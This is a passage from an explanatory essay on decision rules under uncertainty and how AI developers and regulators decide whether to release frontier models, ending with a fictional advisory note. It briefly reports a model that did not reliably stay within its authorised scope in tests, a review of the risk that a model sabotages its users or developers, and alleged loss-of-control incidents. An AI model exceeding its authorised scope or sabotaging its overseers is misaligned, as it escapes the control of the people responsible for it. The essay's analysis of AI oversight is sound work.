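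| Expert who is right | Regret: full | Regret: restricted | Regret: hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 39.1 | 99 |
| B | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| C | 9,900 | 940 | 0 |
| Largest regret | 9,900 | 940 | 99 |

Minimax regret also favours holding back, but the two rules can give different results. If C had said 1 in 1,000, restriction's lowest expected value would be −40, so maximin would still favour holding back. But restriction's largest regret would be 40, compared with 99 for holding back, so minimax regret would favour restriction.

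The economist Charles Manski prefers minimax regret because he considers maximin extremely conservative. In *Credible Climate Planning Under Uncertainty*, Manski (2026) also objects to averaging the forecasts of rival climate models, since nobody has a convincing reason to weight them equally. He and his colleagues instead looked for the climate policy with the smallest maximum regret across the models. In later work, they also treated the rate at which planners discount future costs and benefits as uncertain, to account for disagreement about values.

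Both rules still require someone to judge the experts, because someone has to decide whose estimates to include. If the board leaves out C, both rules favour restriction. If it includes him, his estimate determines the result, however weak his reasons are.

Minimax regret can also, oddly, change a board's choice when an option it would not have chosen is removed. Suppose C says 1.4 in 1,000. The largest regret is then 80 for restriction and 99 for holding back, so the board chooses restriction. If a regulator bans full release, the largest regret of holding back drops to 60 and the board switches to holding back. Defenders can reply that what people regret does depend on what they could have had, but a board would find this hard to explain to its shareholders.

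### More confidence for higher stakes

In *Confidence and decision* (2013), Brian Hill, a decision theorist at HEC Paris, proposes that the larger the stakes, the more confident a decision-maker should be in a probability judgment before using it. Hill imagines a governor who relies on a probability estimate of at most 1 in 100,000 when deciding about a factory. The governor is not confident enough in that estimate to use it when deciding about genetically modified crops, where a mistake could have far worse consequences.

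To apply this to the AI model, the adviser would give the board several ranges, each containing the one before:

| Adviser's confidence in the range | Added risk of full release | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 in 100,000 to 2 in 10,000 | Restricted |
| Medium | 1 in 100,000 to 5 in 10,000 | Restricted |
| High | 1 in a million to 1 in 100 | Hold back |

The board decides how much confidence the stakes require, then applies maximin to the adviser's range for that level of confidence. Hill calls the link between stakes and required confidence the *cautiousness coefficient*, and thinks it reflects the decision-maker's attitudes, much as a preference between outcomes does. This fits the usual division of labour, in which the adviser supplies the ranges and the board chooses how cautious to be.

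If every benefit and loss were a million times smaller, the options would be worth $100, $60 and nothing, and the disaster would cost $1 million. Expected value and ordinary maximin would give the same advice as before. Under Hill's rule, the decision-maker could use the low-confidence range and choose restriction, because a mistake would matter much less.

Hill (2019) argues in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* that a rational person's odds can depend on the size of the bet, which defenders of the standard theory deny. In Hill's example, an urn holds 100 balls, at least 10 of them black and at least 20 white. Someone might pay no more than $100,000 for a bet that pays $1 million if the next ball drawn is black, yet pay much more than 10 cents for the same bet with a $1 prize. This seems reasonable, and Hill shows that such a person need not accept any set of bets that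 guarantees a loss.

Hill also thinks his rule answers the complaint that maximin is too cautious, because the range narrows when little is at stake. This is true for small decisions, but it doesn't help much with catastrophes, where the stakes are nearly always high enough to call for the widest range and the board ends up using ordinary maximin again.

Under another version of the rule, the board prefers one option to another only if the first is better at every probability in the range. No option passes this test against any other on the high-confidence range. Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, describes preferences as indeterminate when confidence is too low for the stakes. A board in that position needs a fallback, such as keeping things as they are while it collects evidence.

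Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Hill want IPCC authors to sort the possible probability distributions for a quantity by plausibility, start with the most plausible, and add the others in stages. The IPCC could then answer the same question at several levels of confidence, with a wider range of probabilities at each higher level.

*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a critical comment on this proposal, argues that nobody has a principled way to rank the distributions. For most climate variables, scientists have barely begun to produce distributions that combine all the evidence. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025) reply, in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, that they never made the commitment the critic attributes to them, and that the IPCC used a version of their procedure in its Sixth Assessment Report. The critic's worry is more serious for a new AI model than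 for the climate, because the adviser's ranges would rest almost entirely on her own judgment. She should tell the board this, but three rough ranges would still be more useful to the board than a single number.

### A better option, or more evidence

All these rules are for choosing from a fixed list of options. In *robust decision-making*, a method RAND researchers helped develop, analysts test each option against many possible futures, find where it fails, and try to redesign it. They look for an option that does acceptably well in most of those futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

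Restricted release fails when the risk is above 6 in 10,000. Suppose the company designs a tighter version, with fewer customers and constant monitoring, that brings a benefit of only 30 but carries a thousandth of the added risk. This version is worth about 30 on A's and B's estimates and 20 on C's, so it beats holding back whichever expert is right. Maximin, minimax regret and the arithmetic mean all favour it. The board can choose it without settling the dispute, but needs evidence that the monitoring cuts the risk a thousandfold. If it cut the risk only a hundredfold, the tighter version would be worth −70 on C's estimate.

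Waiting for evidence is worthwhile only if the evidence could change the decision. A board that gives the three experts equal weight will hold the model back and gain nothing. If a study could show which expert was right, the board would gain 99, 50 or 0 with equal probability. The study would therefore be worth about 50, half the benefit of full release.

Real studies are less reliable. Suppose a test never raises a false alarm and, if C is right, detects the danger 90% of the time. After a clean result, C's weight falls from a third to a little under 5%, just low enough to justify restricted release, and the test is worth only about 5. If the test detects the danger only 80% of the time, a clean result lowers C's weight only to 9%, and the board holds back regardless of the result. It should therefore not pay for that test or delay its decision for it.

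The board also has to count the benefits it loses during a delay. But it can usually release a model later, while it may be unable to recall one it has already released. This is a reason to wait when the delay is likely to produce good evidence.

Sometimes decision-makers can get evidence only by acting first. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013), few researchers had studied how smoking bans would affect bars and restaurants before legislatures passed the first ones. The bans made it possible to measure the effects. Tobacco companies had exaggerated the scientific doubts to delay action. Vaccination and the pasteurisation of milk also met doubts at first but turned out well. Doctors once thought bed rest after a heart attack was beneficial, but it turned out not to be.

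### The precautionary principle

People who want to hold a technology back often appeal to the *precautionary principle*, which in its mild form means that scientific uncertainty doesn't justify postponing protection against a possible harm. In *Public decision-making in the face of uncertainty* (2010), France's Committee for Prevention and Precaution distinguishes precaution from prevention. Prevention applies when assessors can describe the possible outcomes and roughly how likely they are, and precaution when they can't even tell whether a hazard exists or what it would do. Officials often confuse the two. The committee's example is the H1N1 flu vaccination campaign, which people defended as precaution although experts already knew how a pandemic might develop.

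In its strong form, the precautionary principle forbids any action that might cause a catastrophe until somebody proves it safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that this forbids every option, because inaction also carries risks. If the company's model might help stop a pandemic, releasing it could cause a catastrophe and holding it back could allow one. The National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* warns that strict rules on uncertain risks may harm public health if they increase people's exposure to known risks.

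One reply is to compare the risks of acting with the risks of not acting, as the French committee does by always treating inaction as an option. The definition of added risk already requires this comparison. Suppose full release would also prevent an equally bad catastrophe that would otherwise have a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. On B's estimate, the added risk is then zero and full release is the better choice. On C's estimate, the added risk hardly changes and the board should still hold back.

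Another reply is to limit when anyone may invoke the principle. The RPC, a committee that examines the evidence behind proposed British regulations, expects a government department to show good reason to believe that harm could occur. Recorded cases of the harm are the best evidence, followed by harm from something similar, then a strong theoretical argument. A weak evidence base is not enough by itself to justify invoking the principle. The department must also show that nobody is likely to be able to assess the risk well enough before it is too late to intervene, and must consider how precaution could hinder innovation. These conditions exclude merely imagined dangers, so someone who wanted the company to hold back because of C's advice would have to explain how the model could cause a catastrophe.

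The conditions don't settle whether the board should restrict the model or hold it back, and the RPC leaves such trade-offs to the department. With these conditions, the principle is more useful as a procedure for temporary measures than as a rule for choosing between options. The French committee wants officials to publish the grounds for a measure, how long it will last and what would make them lift it. The board could do the same by holding the model back for six months and naming the test results that would allow its release.

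### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

On A's estimate, the expected loss from full release is 1, well below the benefit of 100. But somebody may object that the catastrophe could be human extinction, and that the loss of all future generations makes it a million times worse. On that assumption, even a risk of one in a billion has an expected loss of 1,000, and the experts' dispute no longer matters because all three estimates favour holding back. The same reasoning could stop almost any activity with a conceivable link to extinction, because anyone could win the argument by describing a large enough loss, however weak the evidence.

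Part of the answer, again, is that inaction has remote dangers too. Someone could imagine holding the model back leading to extinction, and if there is no reason to think either story more likely, the two roughly cancel out. This doesn't answer C's warning if C can describe a mechanism that works in only one direction. Some theorists instead limit how bad any outcome can count as being. That keeps expected losses bounded, but the limit is hard to justify, and beyond it a catastrophe could become much larger without counting as any worse.

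A simpler solution is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off. Lawyers use *de minimis* for matters too trivial for a court, and regulators have borrowed the term for risks too small to deserve their attention. As the National Academies explain, chemists can now detect some substances at parts per trillion, and an agency that had to set a standard for each would never finish. A cut-off lets it concentrate on larger risks. Critics worry that this would formally legitimise risks that officials had tolerated only for practical reasons.

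A fixed probability cut-off works badly for catastrophes because it ignores the size of the loss. A one in a million risk of death for each of 10,000 workers means 0.01 expected deaths, but the same chance of an event that kills eight billion people means 8,000. People can also get under the cut-off by dividing a risk into parts. A risk of 1 in 100,000 may have twenty separate causes, each with a probability of only 1 in 2 million. An adviser should therefore add up the risk from all the causes before comparing it with any cut-off.

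The break-even probability is a better cut-off for a single decision, because it falls as the possible loss rises. The company's board can ignore a risk below 4.4 in 100,000, since it would choose full release anyway. But small risks accumulate across decisions. If companies released a thousand models, each with an independent added risk of 4 in 100,000, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 4%. A regulator responsible for all the releases might reasonably set a lower limit than any one board would.

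## AI release decisions

AI developers seldom publish a probability that a new model will cause a catastrophe. They test what the model can do, assign it a level such as "High" or "Critical", and judge whether their safeguards are good enough for that level. A legislator must therefore estimate the size of the risk from the level, the reasons given and the company's release decision.

### From test results to the decision

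Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff run automated tests on every model that could plausibly reach a danger threshold. The thresholds cover capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A "High" capability significantly increases an existing danger, while a "Critical" one could create an unprecedented danger. Staff put the test results in a Capabilities Report. If the model needs safeguards, they also write a Safeguards Report, which includes an assessment of the remaining risk.

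Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then makes the decision and may accept any remaining risk. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

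The group is less independent than the port's nine engineers. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for a year at a time and picks the chair, whose decision is final within the group. Leadership can also decide without the group, so its members can't stop a release by withholding their advice. OpenAI keeps an internal record of the group's reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary or report a suspected breach of the rules, but the framework doesn't provide for a minority statement. OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasons for a major release, but not the group's recommendation, so an outsider might never learn that the chief executive had overruled his advisers.

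These arrangements may soon change. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI preparedness team*.

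Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Its main document for outsiders is now the Risk Report, which it has committed to publishing every three to six months. In it, Anthropic describes what its models can do, how they might cause harm and what protections are in place, and gives an overall judgment of the risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide together. The policy also separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks every developer should do.

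The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the Code, a developer defines measurable tiers of risk in advance, including at least one that its models have not reached. It adds a safety margin in case its tests or safeguards are less reliable than they seem, and goes ahead only if it judges every major risk acceptable. The Code doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, but the developer has to explain its judgment in a report to the EU's AI Office and attach any reports by outside evaluators. An evaluator's objection can therefore reach a regulator even if the public sees only a summary.

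| | OpenAI | Anthropic | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who prepare the Risk Report, sometimes with outside reviewers | The developer's staff and outside evaluators |
| Who decides | Chief executive or someone he designates | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The developer |
| Who may overrule | The board | The board | European Commission, under the AI Act |
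| What outsiders see | Test results and reasons for release, with redactions | Risk Reports and a system card for each model, with redactions | A full report for the AI Office and, where needed, a public summary |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company applies the EU's step. OpenAI considers the scale and probability of harm, then records why it finds the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that judgment.

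But the two OpenAI documents define serious harm very differently. The document for regulators covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The *Preparedness Framework* covers the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model could therefore pose a substantial risk of serious harm under the first definition and almost none under the second.

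OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but doesn't define "sufficiently". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, which makes the framework a weak commitment. The criticism is fair, because "sufficiently", like "negligible", combines an estimate of the risk with a judgment about how much risk people should bear, and the same executives make both.

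OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed in September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains models by trial and error. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, the kind of evidence-based argument that engineers must make for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI calls this standard an aspiration and admits that it is hard to be as rigorous about AI.

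### "Cannot rule out"

OpenAI's statements about its model GPT-6 Astra show how the wording of advice can change within a month. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

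On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote that Astra had done well enough in preliminary tests that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". OpenAI slowed Astra's development while it strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). But Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) points out that OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI wrote that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold.

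On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra did meet it. OpenAI released the model two days later. It gave the most advanced cybersecurity features only to a small group of testers, as it had told Axios it would (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

The phrase "cannot be ruled out" did not help the families of L'Aquila decide what to do. OpenAI's version was more useful because the company attached a consequence to it. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. The burden of proof then falls on whoever claims that the model is less capable. This is sensible when the burden of precautions is small compared with the possible harm, and when further tests can settle the question within weeks.

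Still, a reader in August could not tell whether OpenAI thought there was a 5% or a 90% chance that Astra met the definition. Both "cannot rule out" and "may meet" fit any probability in that range, although the change from the first phrase to the second sounds like an increase.

OpenAI could have given a figure. A company can soon check a forecast of whether a model will meet a published definition, unlike a forecast of extinction, and it can repeat this for every new model. If staff recorded a probability before each model's final tests, outsiders could eventually check their record, as they can with a weather service. Like Cooke's test questions, this would at least expose anyone who was overconfident.

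### "Very low" and "low"

"Critical" describes what a model can do, not how much risk it poses. A highly capable model with strong safeguards and restricted access may be less dangerous than a weaker model that anyone can use. When OpenAI released Astra at the Critical level, readers could infer that the company judged the remaining risk acceptable given its safeguards and access restrictions, but not how large it thought that risk was.

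Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and, two months later, "low" for Claude Opus 5.5. If Anthropic used the words consistently, it thought the newer model carried more risk, but a reader can't tell whether that means twice as much or a hundred times as much.

The size of the risk behind the labels matters more than the difference between them. Recall the company whose board should release its model fully if the added risk is below 4.4 in 100,000 and hold it back if the risk is above 6 in 10,000. This table shows what that board would do under three possible meanings of the labels:

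| What "very low" means | What "low" means | Choice for "very low" | Choice for "low" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | Full release | Full release |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Full release | Restricted release |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | Hold back | Hold back |

A risk label can rise because the model is more dangerous, its safeguards are weaker or the assessors are less certain. Someone comparing two system cards should therefore look for changes in the reasons before drawing any conclusion from a changed label. Comparing labels between companies is even less reliable because there is no agreed common scale.

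Companies may worry, as American intelligence agencies have, that figures would imply too much rigour. They could publish rough probability bands in advance instead. Anthropic might define "very low" as a chance below 1 in 100,000 a year of a specified harm, and then report how confident it is that the risk falls in that band. If its staff can't say whether the risk is nearer 1 in a million or 1 in 1,000, telling readers so would be more useful than calling the risk "low".

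### Small steps that add up

A developer that compares each model only with its predecessor can accept a large risk in small steps. Suppose it will release any model that adds no more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. If it releases ten models that each add exactly that much, the yearly chance will be one percentage point higher than before the first release. If each release instead carries a separate, one-off risk of 0.1%, the chance of at least one catastrophe from ten releases is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or 0.996%.

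If the developer had compared every model with the situation before the first release and set a limit of 0.5 percentage points, it would have stopped at the sixth.

Small improvements from one model to the next are also hard to detect. The trial of AI help for novices in a biology laboratory had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If ten successive models each raised the success rate by 10%, they would together multiply it by about 2.6, but a trial of that size would probably not detect any of the individual increases.

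Advisers have good reasons to compare a new model with the last one. If the old model will stay on sale either way, withholding the new one prevents only the additional harm. Testers can also give both models the same tasks on the same day, which makes the comparison fairly reliable. But the developer chooses to keep the old model on sale. A board judging whether the company's products as a whole are acceptably safe has to count the risks it accepted earlier, including any it could still remove by withdrawing a model.

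A fixed baseline counts those risks, and OpenAI uses one in some of its thresholds. To judge whether a model helps novices create biological weapons, the company compares it with the tools available in 2021. It measures a model's help with AI research against what its own researchers could do in 2024. But fixed baselines become outdated. By 2030, comparing the newest model with 2021 tools will overstate the danger it adds, because some of that danger would remain even if the company deleted the model.

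The EU Code allows developers to skip some steps for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must itself have gone through a full assessment or have been on the market before the Code. This limits how far models can drift over a series of releases that each look almost the same as the last. Anthropic's Risk Reports may also help, because they cover its deployed models together rather than only the latest one.

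Advisers can report both comparisons. The risk that the new model adds to the present situation bears on this release, and the total risk added since a fixed date bears on whether the company should keep making releases like it.

### "Others already offer this"

Developers can also compare a model with what their rivals sell. Suppose three companies could each release a model that would help a terrorist. Once one such model is available, a second or third makes little difference:

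| Companies that release | Yearly chance of a catastrophe | Added by the latest release |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | |
| One | 1.0% | 1.0 percentage point |
| Two | 1.1% | 0.1 |
| Three | 1.2% | 0.1 |

After all three companies have released their models, each can truthfully claim that withdrawing its own would cut the risk by only 0.1 percentage points. These reductions add up to 0.3 points, but the three releases together raised the risk by 1.2 points. No company accepts responsibility for the other 0.9 points, although the risk would be zero if none had released.

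Comparing a new model's risk with the risk from models already released is still appropriate for some decisions. If two rivals have released their models and will not withdraw them, a third company that withholds its model gives up all the model's benefits to prevent a small part of the harm. A company with better safeguards might even reduce the risk by releasing its model and drawing users away from careless competitors. The argument is strongest when people can download the rivals' models, because nobody can then recall them.

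The argument is much weaker when the rival has not released anything yet. "Somebody else will do it soon" is a forecast, and the company making it can help it come true. The argument also depends on rivals doing the same thing whatever this company does. If they are holding back only because this company is, or if its restraint would give a regulator time to act, then its release adds far more than 0.1 points.

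OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

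Under these conditions, OpenAI can't relax its safeguards just because it expects a rival to be careless. But if it only has to be safer than the developer whose release triggered the clause, the most careless company in the industry can set the standard for everyone else. A company could also relax its safeguards several times and find that no single change causes a "meaningful" increase in risk, even if the changes together do.

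Anthropic has had a similar provision. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, approves of its transparency but objects that it relaxes commitments without limiting the damage if prevention fails. He proposes that companies and public bodies file plans in a common registry, stating what they would do in particular scenarios and how they would decide. A company could then check what its rivals intend before citing their behaviour to justify its own.

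OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models in the autumn to work on safety, although this put it at some competitive disadvantage and it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with proof of adequate safeguards required before a model passes each one. They did not specify who would enforce the limits, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

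A regulator with authority over all three companies in the example can ask how the risk would differ if all of them released or none did, which no company can answer alone. The risk is 1.2 percentage points higher if all three release than if none do.

### Staff surveys

Some release decisions depend on questions that no test settles. In 2026 Anthropic surveyed its staff about whether its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher, and published the results in its system cards. A model that could do this work would be a sign that AI was beginning to automate AI research.

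Anthropic asked 16 people about Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Three thought it likely that the model could replace such a researcher after three months of work on the tools around it, and two thought it already could. Some of these five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection, which left none of the 16 supporting either claim.

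Anthropic was right to suspect a misunderstanding. But people can misread a threshold in either direction, and the company followed up only with the five whose answers suggested danger. If two of the other 11 had imagined a harder threshold than the real one, nobody would have found out. The five also had to explain to their employer answers that could have led to stricter and more expensive precautions.

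It would have been fairer to clarify the question for all 16, let them answer again in private, and publish both counts. The IDEA method described earlier works this way. Even then, 16 people are a small sample. If Anthropic had drawn them at random and none had said yes, up to about 17% of its staff could still have thought the model met the threshold.

Anthropic handled the matter differently with Claude Mythos Preview in April. One of 18 respondents thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months' work on its tools. The company suspected that a similar conversation would lower these numbers, but it did not hold one. It published the counts with that comment, so readers could see the original split and judge the company's explanation.

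### Outside reviewers

Outside reviewers can disagree more freely than employees if they see enough evidence and can publish their conclusions. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users or developers. METR agreed that the risk was very low though not negligible, but found some of the supporting analysis weaker than it should have been. A reader who sees only the shared conclusion would miss that criticism, which affects how much confidence the conclusion deserves.

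In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff will work with access to some of its internal systems. Zvi Mowshowitz sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

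These are good rules for publishing a disagreement, but they can't help if a reviewer never sees the relevant evidence. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, NPR, via Boise State Public Radio, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

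The assessors will mostly study how models behave and how well OpenAI tests and monitors them. Mowshowitz complains that none of them has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions. Outsiders currently know least about this step, between the adviser's report and the executive's choice.

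### Models that companies hold back

In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Scientists quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared it to withholding a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the information OpenAI had released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of Oxford wanted a way to find out how companies make such decisions.

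Both points apply even when a company chooses caution. Without a reason and a rough estimate, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI narrowly decided against the release or its advisers were all alarmed. They also can't tell whether it would have released the same model if a rival had been about to launch a better one.

Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about what to do with the companies' most powerful unreleased models. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026), Madison Mills of Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Mills reports that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. Some think researchers can solve the problem, others would keep future models inside the companies, and some would stop training new ones altogether. Several employees feared that executives would put profit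 ahead of safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson answered that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. Anthropic cited a recent model whose training it had postponed to improve security.

The report is good evidence that a serious disagreement exists, but poor evidence of its size. Its two dozen sources know about the debate but are not necessarily all on one side of it, and "many employees" could mean 5% or 50% of staff. Both companies could measure the disagreement by anonymously surveying the staff who work on these models, with separate questions about training, internal use and public release. As Mills quotes them, neither company's reply includes such a count or disputes that staff are divided.

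Anthropic's spokesperson was right that a release decision is only one of the choices. A company that withholds a model from the public but uses it internally still adds some risk. OpenAI seems to accept this too. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published six days before the Axios report, describes separate protections for models in research, in internal use and after release. So an adviser should also estimate the added risk of internal use.

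Outsiders may eventually learn more through the courts. California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, and that the company puts growth ahead of safety (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). No court has tested these claims yet.

Members of Congress have proposed continuous independent evaluation of advanced models and mandatory incident reporting. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that by 4 December they had not agreed on which ideas should become law, and that the main national agreement on outside audits was still the voluntary accord that AI companies signed with President Trump in September. For now, each company decides how much of its internal disagreement to reveal.

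### A specimen note

The following note is an illustration. The model, the developer and all the figures are fictional.

> **Illustration: advice to the Technology Committee on Larkspur 3**
>
> Halden AI can release Larkspur 3 to everyone, release it only to vetted customers, or hold it back. We estimated the chance that, within a year, somebody uses it in a cyberattack costing at least $100 billion. Six of us put the added risk of full release at about 1 in 10,000 (90% range 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 2,500), and three of us put it at about 1 in 1,000 (90% range 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 250). Both figures compare full release with leaving Larkspur 2 on sale. Compared with having neither model on sale, they would be 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 400. No rival offers a similar model. We have low confidence in these estimates, because no such attack has ever happened, but moderate confidence that vetting customers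 would cut the added risk to a tenth. All nine of us accept the test results, but the six expect banks and power companies to repair most flaws before attackers can use them, and the three do not. You valued full release at $100 million, restricted release at $70 million and the average loss from an attack at $500 billion. On these values, restricted release is best if the added risk of full release is between 1 in 15,000 and 1 in 700. Both groups' estimates fall in that range, so we advise restricted release. If vetting only halved the added risk, the six would favour full release and the three would favour holding back. We also propose a four-week repair exercise with banks and power companies. If they repaired nearly every flaw in time, all nine of us would lower our estimates below 1 in 15,000 and advise full release. If they missed most of them, at least seven of us would raise our estimates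 above 1 in 700 and advise holding back.
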